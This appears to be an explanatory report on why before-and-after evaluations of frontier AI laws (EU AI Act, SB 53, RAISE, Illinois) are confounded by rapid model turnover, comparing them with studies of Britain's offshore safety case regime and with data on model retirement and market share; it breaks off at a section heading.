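# Rapid model turnover and the before-and-after evaluation of AI regulation

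## What a before-and-after evaluation measures

A before-and-after evaluation estimates a law's effect by comparing an outcome before and after the law starts to apply. Researchers use this method to study speed limits and smoking bans, mostly because a legislature changes the rules for everyone at once, which leaves no unaffected group for comparison. The method works best when the thing being regulated lasts through both periods. An inspector of offshore oil rigs, for example, can often return to the same platform ten years later. The method is much less suited to frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, because developers replace them within months.

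The European Union's AI Act has rules for general-purpose AI models (models that can do many different tasks, like the ones behind ChatGPT) that began to apply on 2 August 2025. To assess a year later whether the rules have worked, an evaluator can test the leading models of August 2026 and compare the results with those from the summer before, but these will largely be different models. For example, Anthropic's Mythos had a restricted release in April 2026. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of frontier AI rules, Mythos could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. If the 2026 models look more dangerous in a cybersecurity test, that may have nothing to do with the rules. Similarly, they may refuse harmful requests more often because of training methods that developers would have adopted anyway.

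To answer the question properly, the evaluator would need the counterfactual, which is what would have happened in the same period without the law. The law's effect is the gap between that and what did happen:

```
effect = outcome with the law − outcome without the law (same period)
```

An evaluator counts a law's effect from a baseline, which is the outcome measured before the law. People often treat this baseline as the counterfactual, the outcome there would have been without the law, which nobody can observe. The two are equal only if nothing besides the law would have changed the outcome, and with AI models something else nearly always does.

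### Three designs and the assumption behind each

In a hypothetical example, an evaluator sends the same set of harmful requests to the regulated developers' leading models every six months and records the share that the models answer. The share is 20% just before the law applies and 12% a year later.

The simple before-and-after difference is a subtraction, with Y for the outcome:

```
effect = Y(after) − Y(before)
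       = 12 − 20 = −8 percentage points
```

This design uses the baseline as the counterfactual, so the answer is right only if the share would have stayed at 20% without the law. In *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, a 1963 text on research in education, Campbell and Stanley presented the design as a "bad example", though worth using when nothing better is possible. They accepted it for much laboratory physics, where an experimenter can exclude every influence except the treatment. That isn't possible in classrooms or in the AI industry.

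An interrupted time series uses more of the record. The evaluator fits a line to the readings from before the law, extends it past the start date and reads the effect as the departure from it. Say the four half-yearly readings up to the start date were 29, 26, 23 and 20%. The share was already falling by three points each half-year. With time t in half-years from the last reading before the law:

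```
expected without the law:  Y(t) = 20 − 3t
one year on (t = 2):       20 − 6 = 14
effect:                    12 − 14 = −2 percentage points
```

So the existing trend accounts for three quarters of the drop. Evaluators usually estimate the trend and any change after the law in one equation, Y(t) = a + bt + cD + dDt, where D is 0 before the law and 1 after it. Here c measures a sudden jump and d measures a change in slope. If the reading at six months was 16%, the example has no jump (c = 0) and a slope steeper by one point per half-year (d = −1), which looks more like a gradual change in practice than an abrupt one on the start date.

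The design works only if the old trend would have continued without the law and nothing else changed it at about the same time. The trend here is a straight line drawn through only four points, and it can't continue indefinitely because it would reach zero a little over three years after the law. Each point also comes from a different set of models, so the line depends on what the industry releases. A run of unusually good or bad releases just after the start date would look exactly like an effect of the law.

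Difference-in-differences brings in a comparison group outside the law's reach. The evaluator subtracts the comparison group's change from the regulated group's change. If the share for unregulated developers' models went from 30% to 25% over the same year:

```
effect = (regulated after − regulated before)
         − (comparison after − comparison before)
       = (12 − 20) − (25 − 30)
       = −8 − (−5) = −3 percentage points
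```

Campbell and Stanley wrote of experiments that a comparison group controls for outside events to the extent that those events would have produced the same change in both groups. The groups may start at different levels, but the comparison is valid only if both would have changed by the same amount without the law (statisticians call this parallel trends) and the law did not affect the comparison group. If unregulated developers copied the regulated ones, the law had a spillover, an effect on people or products it does not cover, and subtracting the comparison group's change removes part of the law's real effect.

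The estimate also depends on whether "the same amount" means the same number of percentage points or the same proportion. The comparison group's share fell by five points, or one sixth. If the regulated group's share had also fallen by one sixth without the law, it would have reached 16.7%, and the estimated effect would be −4.7 points instead of −3. We can't tell from these four numbers alone which assumption is right.

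The same 12% reading has now produced estimates of a fall of eight, two, three and nearly five points. The measurement contains no error, and the estimates differ only because they are based on different counterfactuals.

### Threats to the comparison

Campbell and Stanley drew up a list of eight things that can produce a difference between measurements and that a researcher can mistake for the effect of a treatment. In plain words:

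- History: some other event between the two measurements moves the outcome.
- Maturation: the subjects change with the mere passage of time, as pupils grow older or more tired.
- Testing: taking the first test changes the score on the next one.
- Instrumentation: the measuring instrument changes, or the people who do the scoring do.
- Statistical regression: a group picked for its extreme scores drifts back towards the average on the next test, whatever anyone does to it.
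- Selection: the groups differed from the start.
- Experimental mortality: members drop out unevenly, so the averages no longer cover comparable members.
- Selection-maturation interaction: the groups would have changed at different speeds anyway.

History, meaning outside events that occur between the two measurements, becomes a bigger problem as the gap between them grows, and a year is a long gap in AI. In one classroom study from 1940, students were reading Nazi propaganda when France fell, and Campbell and Stanley thought the news was more likely than the reading to have changed their attitudes.

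Experimental mortality, the loss of subjects during a study, may be the closest match to the problem of model replacement. Campbell and Stanley illustrate it with a study that compares first-year college students with final-year ones and credits college with the difference, even though some of it arises because some students dropped out. A researcher can avoid the problem by following the same students from start to finish. An evaluator of AI law can rarely follow the same models this way, because few stay at the frontier, or in service, long enough.

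Which threat to validity applies, and how to remedy it, also depends on whether the evaluator follows developers or model versions. If the evaluator follows developers, a better model is a kind of maturation, since the company has changed but is still there to measure. If the evaluator follows model versions, each a fixed set of trained weights released under a name, the same event means that one member has left the group and another has joined.

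Early reaction is missing from the eight, perhaps because pupils seldom change their behaviour in expectation of a future lesson. But companies read bills before they pass, and may make changes because they expect a law. Such changes, made before the law binds them, are called anticipatory compliance, and they contaminate the baseline. Suppose developers in the example had cut the share from 24% to 20% only because they expected the law. The simple difference would then omit four percentage points of the law's effect. The interrupted time series may be even further off, since it treats the early reaction as part of the old trend.

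### The laws and their dates

By December 2026 the EU and three American states had laws aimed at the developers of frontier models. The EU's rules are the broadest. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), every provider of a general-purpose model must document certain information for authorities or for companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce risks of large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over the model.

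For the first year, these duties applied but the Commission could not enforce them. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office can demand access to a model for testing, fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, or require it to withdraw a model, according to the European Commission's help desk for the Act. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) confirms that the "Omnibus" package postponed the Act's main requirements for high-risk systems but did not change this date.

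A voluntary Code of Practice accompanies the Act. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and companies that sign it can show compliance with the Act by following it. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta declined to sign, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), and has to demonstrate compliance some other way.

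California's SB 53 imposes lighter requirements. Large developers must publish a safety framework, a policy on how they will assess and manage severe risks from their models (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025, *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*). The developer chooses what goes into the framework and then has to follow it; Kodama and Chen put the penalty for breaking it at up to $1 million per violation. A developer must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The law protects certain employees from retaliation if they report dangers. It took effect at the start of 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), another law firm.

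Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments that changed New York's RAISE Act to align it with California's law. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the main remaining differences are a 72-hour limit for incident reports and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services with broad power to write rules. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes Illinois as the first state to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* delays both the audit and the safety framework requirements until 2028.

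| Rules | Adopted | First duties apply | Later steps | Source for the dates of application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | June 2024 | 2 August 2025 | Enforcement from 2 August 2026 | European Commission |
| California SB 53 | September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | Yearly state review of who is covered, from 2027 | Davis Wright Tremaine; Singer and Phillips-Robins |
| New York RAISE Act | December 2025, amended March 2026 | 1 January 2027 | First yearly report to state leaders due in January 2028 | Davis Wright Tremaine |
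| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | July 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | Illinois General Assembly |

All three state laws were still on the books in October 2026, when AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) surveyed them. Their future is less certain because a presidential order directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they judge too burdensome. Davis Wright Tremaine sees the California and New York laws as possible prime targets.

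An evaluator has to pick one date to divide before from after, and the European timetable makes that difficult. The duties began in August 2025, but penalties for ignoring them did not begin until August 2026. The AI Office had already spent the year between in compliance talks with developers, and the European Commission's view is that "in one important way, nothing changes in August". The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) gives August 2027 as the start of enforcement for models that were on the market before the rules applied, though it is unclear how many of those models will still be in use by then.

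The laws also apply to the same companies one after another. Campbell and Stanley call this problem multiple-treatment interference and warn that "the effects of prior treatments are not usually erasable". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI came under the EU duties in August 2025 and SB 53 five months later. A baseline for New York's RAISE Act, taken in late 2026, will describe developers that have been subject to a near-identical Californian law for a year. A before-and-after study of the Act can therefore detect little more than what it adds, such as faster incident reports. The study could find no effect even if the two laws together had a large one.

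A before-and-after comparison also picks up the effects of other events in the same period. By CSIS's account, within six months of SB 53 taking effect, the release of Mythos had renewed the White House's interest in safety, and a June order set up a voluntary scheme for companies to give the government early access to new models. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements for federal testing before release. Any of these events could have made a developer more careful in 2026, even without California's law.

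### Four kinds of outcome

Whether a law "worked" also depends on what the evaluator measures. A law on frontier AI might change paperwork (what developers publish and file), developer conduct (what they do inside the company), model behaviour (what the models do when people use them) or harm (what happens to people and property). An improvement in one may not lead to an improvement in the next. In the findings that ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, the legislators' stated intent is to create more transparency, with safety depending in part on the developers. An evaluator could therefore find that SB 53 increased transparency as intended and still not know whether any model became safer.

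Paperwork is the easiest to measure. An evaluator can check whether a company's framework is on its website, and the framework remains when a model is replaced because it belongs to the developer. In the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the legislature found that the major developers had already made such frameworks an industry practice, though not all gave enough information. The baseline is therefore not zero, and the evaluator should compare what the documents contain before and after, not just count them.

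Counting the reports that developers must publish for each new model can mislead in another way. If a developer releases four models one year and reports on all four, then releases ten the next year and reports on eight, the number of reports doubles while compliance falls from 100% to 80%.

Developer conduct is harder to see. The Code of Practice recommends giving pre-release testers at least twenty business days of access to a model, as Kodama and Chen note. An evaluator could track the length of access across releases, because developers' testing practices outlast individual models. But developers may redact what they publish, and they seldom volunteer how long their testers had. The Illinois audits should make some of this information available from 2028, although there will be no audits from before the law to compare them with.

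Model replacement distorts a before-and-after comparison most when the evaluation measures model behaviour. A test of whether models help with cyberattacks gives a clear result for each model on each date. But the difference between the dates combines the law's effect with the effects of every other change between model generations, such as more training data, new methods and commercial pressure to refuse less. This mixing of effects is called confounding, and more precise testing would not remove it.

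The laws are ultimately meant to prevent harm, and the state laws target a kind that is hard to study by counting incidents. All three define a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Suppose such a disaster would happen on average once every 20 years without the law and once every 40 years with it. If disasters occur independently of each other, the chance of a year without one is about 95% without the law and 97.5% with it, so a disaster-free year is likely either way. The chance of ten such years in a row is 61% without the law and 78% with it. Even a decade without a disaster would therefore be weak evidence that the law worked, and other things besides the law will change in ten years of AI development.

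Smaller incidents are more useful to an evaluator because they are more frequent. Signatories of the EU's Code must report even a single death or a serious cybersecurity breach, which may produce enough cases to compare from year to year. But mandatory reporting begins only when the rules do, so a jump from no reports to twenty would reflect the new duty to report. Without an independent count from earlier years, the evaluator has only a measurement taken after the treatment. Campbell and Stanley call this a one-shot case study and considered such studies "of almost no scientific value". New York and Illinois will also anonymise and aggregate their yearly incident summaries, so outside researchers may be unable to tell which models were involved or whether those models are still in use.

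## The offshore safety case regime as a benchmark

Offshore safety rules should be far easier to evaluate than rules for AI models, because oil platforms stay in service for decades. Britain is a good test case because its offshore industry has worked under the same basic regime since 1993 and researchers have studied it repeatedly. They could measure much more than anyone can with AI models, but they still had trouble telling what the rules themselves had achieved.

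### Piper Alpha and the safety case

On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, and killed 167 people. Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp, in *What Difference has the Cullen Report made?*, trace the explosions to a leak of condensate, a flammable mix of hydrocarbons, from a pump that workers had restarted after maintenance. Lord Cullen led a public inquiry and published 106 recommendations in November 1990 (Barrell, 1992). The government put the central one into law as the Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992, which took effect in May 1993. Responsibility for offshore safety also passed from the Department of Energy to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national workplace safety regulator.

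A safety case is a document that an operator writes about one particular installation. According to HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995), it must show that the operator has adequate systems for managing safety and will reduce the risks from major accidents to the lowest level that is reasonably practicable. Earlier rules had prescribed specific measures, but the 1992 regulations set a goal and let the operator decide how to meet it, much as California's SB 53 lets AI developers write their own safety frameworks. However, an offshore operator may not operate an installation unless HSE has accepted its safety case. *U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges* (Baily, 1996) reports that by the deadline of November 1995, HSE had accepted 225 safety cases for existing installations and refused none, though it accepted many only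 after operators had committed to major improvements.

### The 70% estimate

HSE had planned to wait until about two years after the deadline before evaluating the regulations. The commission that oversaw it wanted an answer sooner, so HSE published an interim evaluation in 1995, while companies were still making the changes. The most striking result was that the risk of death had fallen by about 70%.

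To get this figure, HSE staff picked out thirteen safety cases that contained enough numbers for a comparison. In each one, the operator had calculated the yearly chance that a worker would be killed, first as things stood and then with all the planned improvements in place. HSE converted these risks into expected deaths. It assumed two workers for every place on board, because half the workforce is ashore at any time. For a steel platform that opened in 1978 and held 155 people, the published figures work out roughly like this:

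```
before: 310 workers × 0.0039  = 1.21 expected deaths a year
after:  310 workers × 0.00083 = 0.26 expected deaths a year
```

Expected deaths across all thirteen installations fell from 4 a year to 1.19, a 70% reduction. Three old platforms accounted for 82% of that reduction.

The 70% is therefore a forecast based on operators' own calculations about work that many of them had not yet finished. HSE did not count any deaths or accidents to produce it, and called the result a "predicted potential" for fewer deaths. A year later Baily, who worked for HSE, omitted that qualification and described the same finding as an estimate that average individual risk "had been reduced by about 70%".

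The size of the fall also depends on the averaging method. HSE gives more weight to installations with more workers. If each of the thirteen installations counts equally, the average risk falls by only about half. Most of the difference between the two averages comes from one small, normally unmanned installation, which had the highest risk of all and no expected improvement. Both averages are valid, but HSE's describes the risk to workers, while the equal-weight average describes the risk across installations.

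HSE argued that many of the uncertainties would cancel out in a before-and-after comparison, and some errors do. If an operator's model estimates the risk at twice its real level in both calculations, the percentage fall is unaffected. But if the operator overestimates how much a new fire barrier will help, the error affects only the "after" figure. Operators also had a reason to be optimistic, because they wanted HSE to accept their safety cases. The thirteen installations, with about 8% of the offshore workforce, were not a random sample.

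Even a perfect measurement of the fall would not have shown how much of it the regulations caused. HSE acknowledged that the three old platforms were undergoing major work partly for commercial reasons. It had also hired University of Aberdeen researchers to interview managers. Nine of 21 companies said the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety, and ten of the other twelve said the main influence was the Cullen Report. The researchers also estimated that by the end of 1995 the industry had spent or committed £2.3–2.6 billion on safety in response to the disaster and the inquiry, and attributed about half of that to the regulations.

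Companies had known since 1990 that safety cases were coming, and HSE accepted that companies had probably made some improvements in anticipation. This makes it hard to choose a baseline. A 1988 baseline would credit the regulations with the industry's whole reaction to Piper Alpha, including emergency valves that a separate law required from 1989. A 1993 baseline would leave out everything companies did early because they expected the regulations.

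### Counting leaks

Disasters like Piper Alpha are too rare to track from year to year, but the oil and gas leaks that can cause them are common. HSE has recorded these leaks, known as hydrocarbon releases, since 1 October 1992, following another of Cullen's recommendations (HSE, *Hydrocarbon releases system*). Over the next two decades, operators reported 4,294 leaks, and HSE classed 192 of them as major.

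Acheampong and colleagues used these records to look for a trend between 1995 and 2011. They left out leaks of substances such as diesel and lubricants, and matched the rest to an inventory of every structure that had operated in British waters. They then grouped installations by type, region, water depth and age, and modelled the number of releases in each group each year. In simplified form:

```
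ln(expected releases) = a + b × year
                        + effects of type, region, depth and age
                        + ln(number of installations)
```

The last term turns the count into a rate per installation, so that releases do not appear to fall just because platforms close. The trend is b, and e^b is the ratio of one year's rate to the previous year's. The researchers first fitted a Poisson model, a standard model for counts that assumes the variance equals the mean. The actual variance was nearly four times that, so they also fitted a negative binomial model, which allows for the extra variation.

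The ratio was 0.968 in the Poisson model and 0.964 in the negative binomial, so releases fell by 3.2% or 3.6% a year. Over the sixteen years from 1995 to 2011, that compounds to a fall of 41% or 44%. (Acheampong and colleagues also report a 21% reduction over the period, but this treats an average effect of −0.21 releases as a percentage.) In the negative binomial model, installations in more than 100 metres of water had about twice as many releases as those in shallower water, and installations aged 15–20 years had 77% more than those under five years old.

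The trend is much less certain once the model includes the oil price, which can affect both how hard companies work their platforms and how much they spend on safety:

| What the model includes | Yearly change, Poisson | Yearly change, negative binomial |
|---|---|---|
| Year and installation characteristics | −3.2% | −3.6% |
| The same, plus oil price | −0.8% | −5.1% |
| The same, plus oil price and production | +2.1% | −2.9% |

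Only the two estimates in the first row are statistically significant at the 5% level. The others don't show that the decline was due to oil prices, and in one of them the estimated decline is steeper. Oil prices rose over much of the period, so it is hard to separate their effect from the effect of time with these data.

A straight-line trend also doesn't show when the fall happened. When each year is estimated separately, the adjusted release rate stays within about 8% of its 1995 level until 2004, then drops to around 40% below that level in 2008–2010. The estimate for 2011 is almost five times the 1995 level, but with a very large margin of error. If the 1992 regulations caused the drop after 2004, they took more than a decade to do so. That's possible, since better management may take years to reduce leaks. But revised regulations came into force in April 2006, according to HSE's *The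 Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 2005 (SI 2005/3117) Post Implementation Review* (2020). HSE had also set targets for cutting the more serious releases, according to its *Offshore hydrocarbon releases 2001-2008*, and in the same years equipment was ageing and there were new efforts to cut costs.

The study's biggest limitation is that it has no baseline from before the regime. The records begin almost two years after the Cullen Report and one month before the government made the regulations, and the analysis begins in 1995. The study therefore describes a trend under the regime. An interrupted time series would need several years of data from before the law, and nobody can collect them now because the systematic count was part of the reform.

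Whether safety appears to have improved or worsened also depends on which leaks an evaluator counts. Between 1997/98 and 2001/02, major releases fell from 13 to 4 a year, but minor ones rose from 66 to 128 and the total rose from 218 to 241, according to HSE's *OFFSHORE HYDROCARBON RELEASES DOWN IN 2001/2*. Operators may have had more small leaks, or they may have reported more of them.

### Later reviews and major accidents

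HSE later funded an attempt at a proper counterfactual. In 1996 the government had amended the regulations to require an independent expert to check each installation's safety-critical equipment, replacing an older system of certificates. The researchers tried to compare the costs and benefits of the new system with those of keeping the old one. HSE's *An evaluation of current legislative requirements for verification* reports that they found too little cost data and could not isolate the effect of the change from other influences, so they interviewed people in the industry instead.

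Opinion was also the main evidence on safety when the regulations came up for review again, after a new version in 2015. Burger (2019), in *Post Implementation Review (PIR) of The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive)*, set out to establish whether the risks from major accidents had fallen. HSE did this by asking people whether they agreed that a safety case is the most effective way to manage those risks. Twenty of 21 respondents from companies and trade bodies agreed, as did 12 of 14 safety representatives and 13 of 14 HSE inspectors. Burger concluded that the regime was still "fit for purpose". Such broad agreement among workers, companies and inspectors who know the industry well is some evidence in the regime's favour. But many of them had helped to run the system they were judging, and their belief that safety cases work best doesn't show how far the risk has fallen.

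The final review, HSE's *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* (2020), recommended keeping the rules, although respondents did not think the 2015 version had made workers safer. HSE and the industry had agreed that it was too early to judge the full impact and that companies would need at least five years' experience to provide meaningful data. Five years would cover several generations of AI models.

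Evidence from outside Britain also suggests that major accidents can continue while everyday safety improves. In an analysis published by Hart Energy, the risk-management company DNV GL found that some kinds of reportable workplace incident had become ten times rarer over 20 to 30 years, while the rate of major accidents was not dropping significantly. Insurance claims for large property losses in the oil and gas industry showed no clear reduction between 1994 and 2013. These figures cover many countries and include onshore plants, so we can't use them to judge whether the British regulations failed, but they show that an evaluator shouldn't use minor injuries as a proxy for disasters.

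The recent British record is mixed. HSE warned the industry in 2018 about stagnating safety performance, according to its *Process safety leadership findings of Energy Division inspection programme* (2025). Yet OEUK's *Quarterly HCR Stats 2025 Quarter 4* (2026) shows no major releases in 2024 or 2025. That result depends partly on classification, because HSE (2025) noted that some significant gas releases in 2024 had received a lower rating based on where they occurred or how likely they were to escalate.

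### What stability made possible

Offshore researchers had advantages over anyone who studies AI laws. HSE takes 25 years as the typical life of a production installation, and one installation in the 1995 evaluation had been running since 1968. Acheampong and colleagues could therefore follow the same structures for years and adjust for their age and location. The hazard also stayed the same, since a gas leak can still cause an explosion, as it did in 1988. For most of the period, HSE counted one outcome, releases, in largely the same way, although the rules for classifying them changed in 2014 and 2015.

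Offshore technology was never completely static. Operators were already cutting crews and moving to remote operation in 1995. According to OSPAR, the body that protects the marine environment of the north-east Atlantic, the number of British subsea installations grew by 9% between 2012 and 2016. But researchers could describe these changes and partly adjust for them.

Stability could not provide an untreated comparison group. The regulations covered every installation in British waters, so there were no similar British platforms without safety cases. Foreign platforms were a poor substitute because many belonged to the same companies. In the 1995 evaluation, 15 of 16 operating companies said the British rules had benefited their operations overseas, and three large ones had applied the safety case approach worldwide. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster, the EU modelled its offshore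 directive on the British regime, which left even fewer places for comparison.

Norway may be the closest match. *Risk Level project in Norwegian oil and gas* (Vinnem, 2025) reports that major leaks and other warning signs of disaster there fell from around 100 a year soon after 2000 to below 40 by 2013, then levelled off for almost a decade. Larger hydrocarbon leaks fell from about 40 a year to six in 2012. But Norway had its own strict regulator and required companies to keep improving safety. A difference-in-differences comparison with Britain would therefore estimate the difference between the effects of two sets of rules, which could be close to zero even if both worked well. Norway's leaks also fell sharply without the British regulations, so at least part of Britain's decline may have had other causes.

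## How quickly frontier models are replaced

A British offshore platform typically lasts about 25 years, so a three-year study covers roughly an eighth of its life. How such a study compares with the life of an AI model depends on what counts as replacement. Developers release new versions every few weeks and keep each one available for a year or more, but most customers move to newer models long before developers switch the old one off.

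An evaluator needs to know three measures of turnover. The interval between releases determines how many new models a law will cover during a study. The service life, which runs from a version's release until its developer stops serving it, limits how long a researcher can retest that version. How long a version keeps a large share of use determines how long its test results describe the models that most people are using.

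### The interval between releases

Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists an earliest retirement date for each current Claude model, one year after its release, so the list also shows how often the company releases models. Anthropic released five versions of its Opus model between 5 February and 22 September 2026, six to ten weeks apart, and released Sonnet, Fable and Mythos models in the same months.

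Across the industry, the interval depends on which releases an evaluator counts. Epoch AI, a research group, lists the reasoning models that set successive records on its capabilities index. They include o1-mini in September 2024, o1 that December, Gemini 2.5 Pro at the end of March 2025 and o3 sixteen days later. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) used a looser definition of the frontier, counting any version in the top tenth for capability among those on sale when it appeared, and found about eleven a year. It also looked at four leading models and found that rivals released something of similar or greater capability more than once every two weeks.

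There are almost no periods without a new frontier model release. If an evaluator tries to isolate a law's effect by testing models just before and just after its start date, some developer will probably release a comparable model in between, even if the tests are only a month apart.

### Service life

Zhang and colleagues collected the published retirement dates of 141 dated model versions from four developers and found a median service life of 16 months. OpenAI's median was 18 months, Anthropic's 16, Mistral's 11 and Google's 10.

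Many of these versions were still in service in November 2026. Leaving them out would make the median too low, because long-lived versions are the least likely to have gone. The researchers therefore used the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which medical statisticians use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study:

```
S(t) = product of (1 − d/n) over every age up to t at which a version retired

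d = number of versions that retired at that age
n = number still in service and under observation just before it
```

S(t) is the estimated share of versions still in service at age t, and the median service life is the age at which S(t) falls to one half. A version that is ten months old and still in service counts towards n up to ten months and then drops out of the calculation. The method can't correct for missing records, and Google's list omits models it retired before November 2025.

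*Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (2026) gives a similar median of 16.4 months for 22 retirements at three companies. This is only modest support, because both figures rely on the developers' own dates and the smaller set excludes every version still in service.

Anthropic retired eight models in 2026, from Opus 3 in January to Sonnet 4.5 at the end of November. Going by the dates in the models' names, Opus 3 had been in service for 22 months and Sonnet 4.5 for 14. Opus 4.1 was available for exactly a year, from 5 August 2025 to 5 August 2026. It was released three days after the EU's duties for general-purpose models began and was retired three days after the Commission became able to enforce them.

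On 2 August 2025, the day those duties began, Anthropic was serving eight older Claude versions. It had removed all eight from its own platforms by mid-June 2026, before enforcement started. Some may have remained available elsewhere for longer, because Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for the Claude models they host. An evaluator who returned to Anthropic's own service after a year could not have retested any of the eight there.

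OpenAI retires models in batches. According to its *Deprecations*, the company retired several early GPT-4 versions on 26 March 2026 and fifteen models, mostly specialised for tasks such as coding and search, on 23 July. It scheduled another batch for 23 October, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and o1. The original GPT-5 is due to be retired on 11 December, 16 months after its release. Service lives vary widely. The GPT-4 version in the October batch dates from June 2023, more than three years earlier, while GPT-4.5 preview lasted less than five months in 2025.

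OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models, and Anthropic at least 60 days, which leaves little time for a final round of tests. Retirement dates can also be open-ended or change. Google has listed Gemini 2.5 Pro's retirement as "not before" 16 October 2026, and *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) reports that the company postponed the end of Gemini 2.0 Flash from 31 March to 1 June 2026. OpenAI may also retire a model early if safety or compliance concerns require it. A law could therefore cause the riskiest models to be retired sooner, and a study that tests only the models still available would miss that part of the law's effect.

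Retirement doesn't have to be permanent. Anthropic retires models because keeping them publicly available is costly and complex, according to its *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, but it has committed to preserving their weights. It could therefore, in principle, let a regulator retest an old model. Open-weight models are even easier to retest, since anyone can download the weights and keep a copy.

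Developers may also replace a model without changing its name. For its fairness audit, *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) gave the same business pitch to several developers' models on 14 September 2025, with a repeat planned for exactly a year later. By then, only OpenAI's original model was still available under its identifier. Google replaced one of the audited models with a newer one under the same identifier.

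A before-and-after study has to record the exact version it tested, which researchers seldom do. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) examined 74,029 papers on language technology. These papers gave an exact version in only 14% of their mentions of the main closed models, which are available only through a company's service. About a third of the papers that used these models relied on at least one version that the developer had since shut down.

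### Share of use

A model version loses most of its market share long before it leaves service. Zhang and colleagues measured this using sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models from nearly every major company. They reconstructed weekly sales from February 2024 to October 2026, mostly using archived copies of the marketplace's public rankings. Their data cover 358 versions from 41 model developers.

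The researchers calculated each version's weekly revenue by multiplying the number of tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes) by the list price, then divided it by the revenue of all paid versions to get the version's share. They measured each decline from week four because customers are still adopting a version in its first weeks. Twelve weeks later, the median frontier version had lost half its share. After twenty weeks it had lost three quarters, and after a year it had about 4% of its week-four share left.

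The study's central estimate of this loss is 3.2 log points a year, meaning that the natural logarithm of the share falls by 3.2:

```
share left after one year = e^(−3.2) = about 4%
half-life                 = ln 2 / 3.2 = 0.22 years, or about 11 weeks
```

The half-life is the time it takes the share to halve. It is slightly below twelve weeks because the formula assumes a constant rate of decline, while the twelve-week figure comes directly from the median path. Other measures put the decline at 2.4 to 3.6 log points over a year, which would leave 9% to 3% of the original share.

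A version's weights don't change, so it loses share mainly because newer models are released. Zhang and colleagues attribute about four fifths of the loss to newer versions from rival developers, and most of the rest to the developer's own newer releases. Price changes had almost no effect. A developer's existing model would therefore lose most of its share over a year even if the developer released nothing new. The loss can also be sudden. Claude 3.5 Sonnet took more than 80% of paid revenue in early 2025, then lost three quarters of that share within four weeks of its successor's release.

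Developers typically announce a version's retirement 11 months after its release, when it has only about 2.5% of its peak share left. Some of the remaining users stay until the shutdown. Kim searched public code for changes that replaced a retired model and estimated that 82% came after the shutdown date. Many of these late changes looked like planned updates, and some of the projects may no longer have been in use, so the 82% figure is not an estimate of how many applications broke.

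The capability that a developer carries into its next versions, including its data, methods and infrastructure, lasts much longer than the advantage of a single version. Zhang and colleagues studied 47 releases that improved a developer's position relative to the five leading developers, and tracked how quickly rivals caught up. The developer's advantage shrank by 0.5 to 0.7 log points a year, about a fifth or a sixth of the rate for a single version. At that pace, 50–60% of the advantage remains after a year.

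This contrast is one reason to consider evaluating developers instead of versions, but the estimate is imprecise. With a stricter definition of an improvement, the 90% interval runs from slightly below zero to 1.09 log points. The estimate also measures a lead in capability, and a company can keep that lead while its safety practices change completely.

### What the marketplace leaves out

OpenRouter's customers probably switch models more readily than most, because they are mainly software developers who want the option to switch and can do so by editing one line of code. The data exclude large companies with negotiated contracts, which tend to switch more slowly because they must test a new model in their own systems. The data also exclude AI companies' own consumer products, where turnover may be at least as fast because a company can change the default model for everyone on the day of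 a release.

A version's share can fall without its use falling. The marketplace's revenue grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier version's first year. Among the 28 frontier versions still on sale after a year, the median version had lost about 91% of its share but only 8% of its revenue. This market grew unusually fast. If it had grown at the same rate as the total revenue of OpenAI or Anthropic, the median version's revenue would have fallen by 67–78%.

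An evaluator should choose between share and absolute use based on the outcome being studied. Share better shows how the typical model in use behaves. Harm depends more on absolute use, so an old version that gives dangerous answers could do as much damage a year later as it did when it was popular, if people still use it as much.

The speed also varies with what people use the models for:

| Use | Half-life of a frontier version's share |
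|---|---|
| Programming | 9 weeks |
| Science | 15 weeks |
| Legal | 22 weeks |
| Role-play | 29 weeks |
| Health | 38 weeks |
| Translation | No decline in the first year |

Programming makes up about half of the traffic that OpenRouter classifies, so it dominates the overall figure. An evaluator studying health advice would have about four times as long as one studying code before a version lost half its share. The translation result is partly due to customers continuing to adopt a version for most of its first year, which offsets the losses. But old versions do last longer in translation, where those more than a year old handled 12% of tokens in 2026, compared with 0.2% in programming.

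### Use in science

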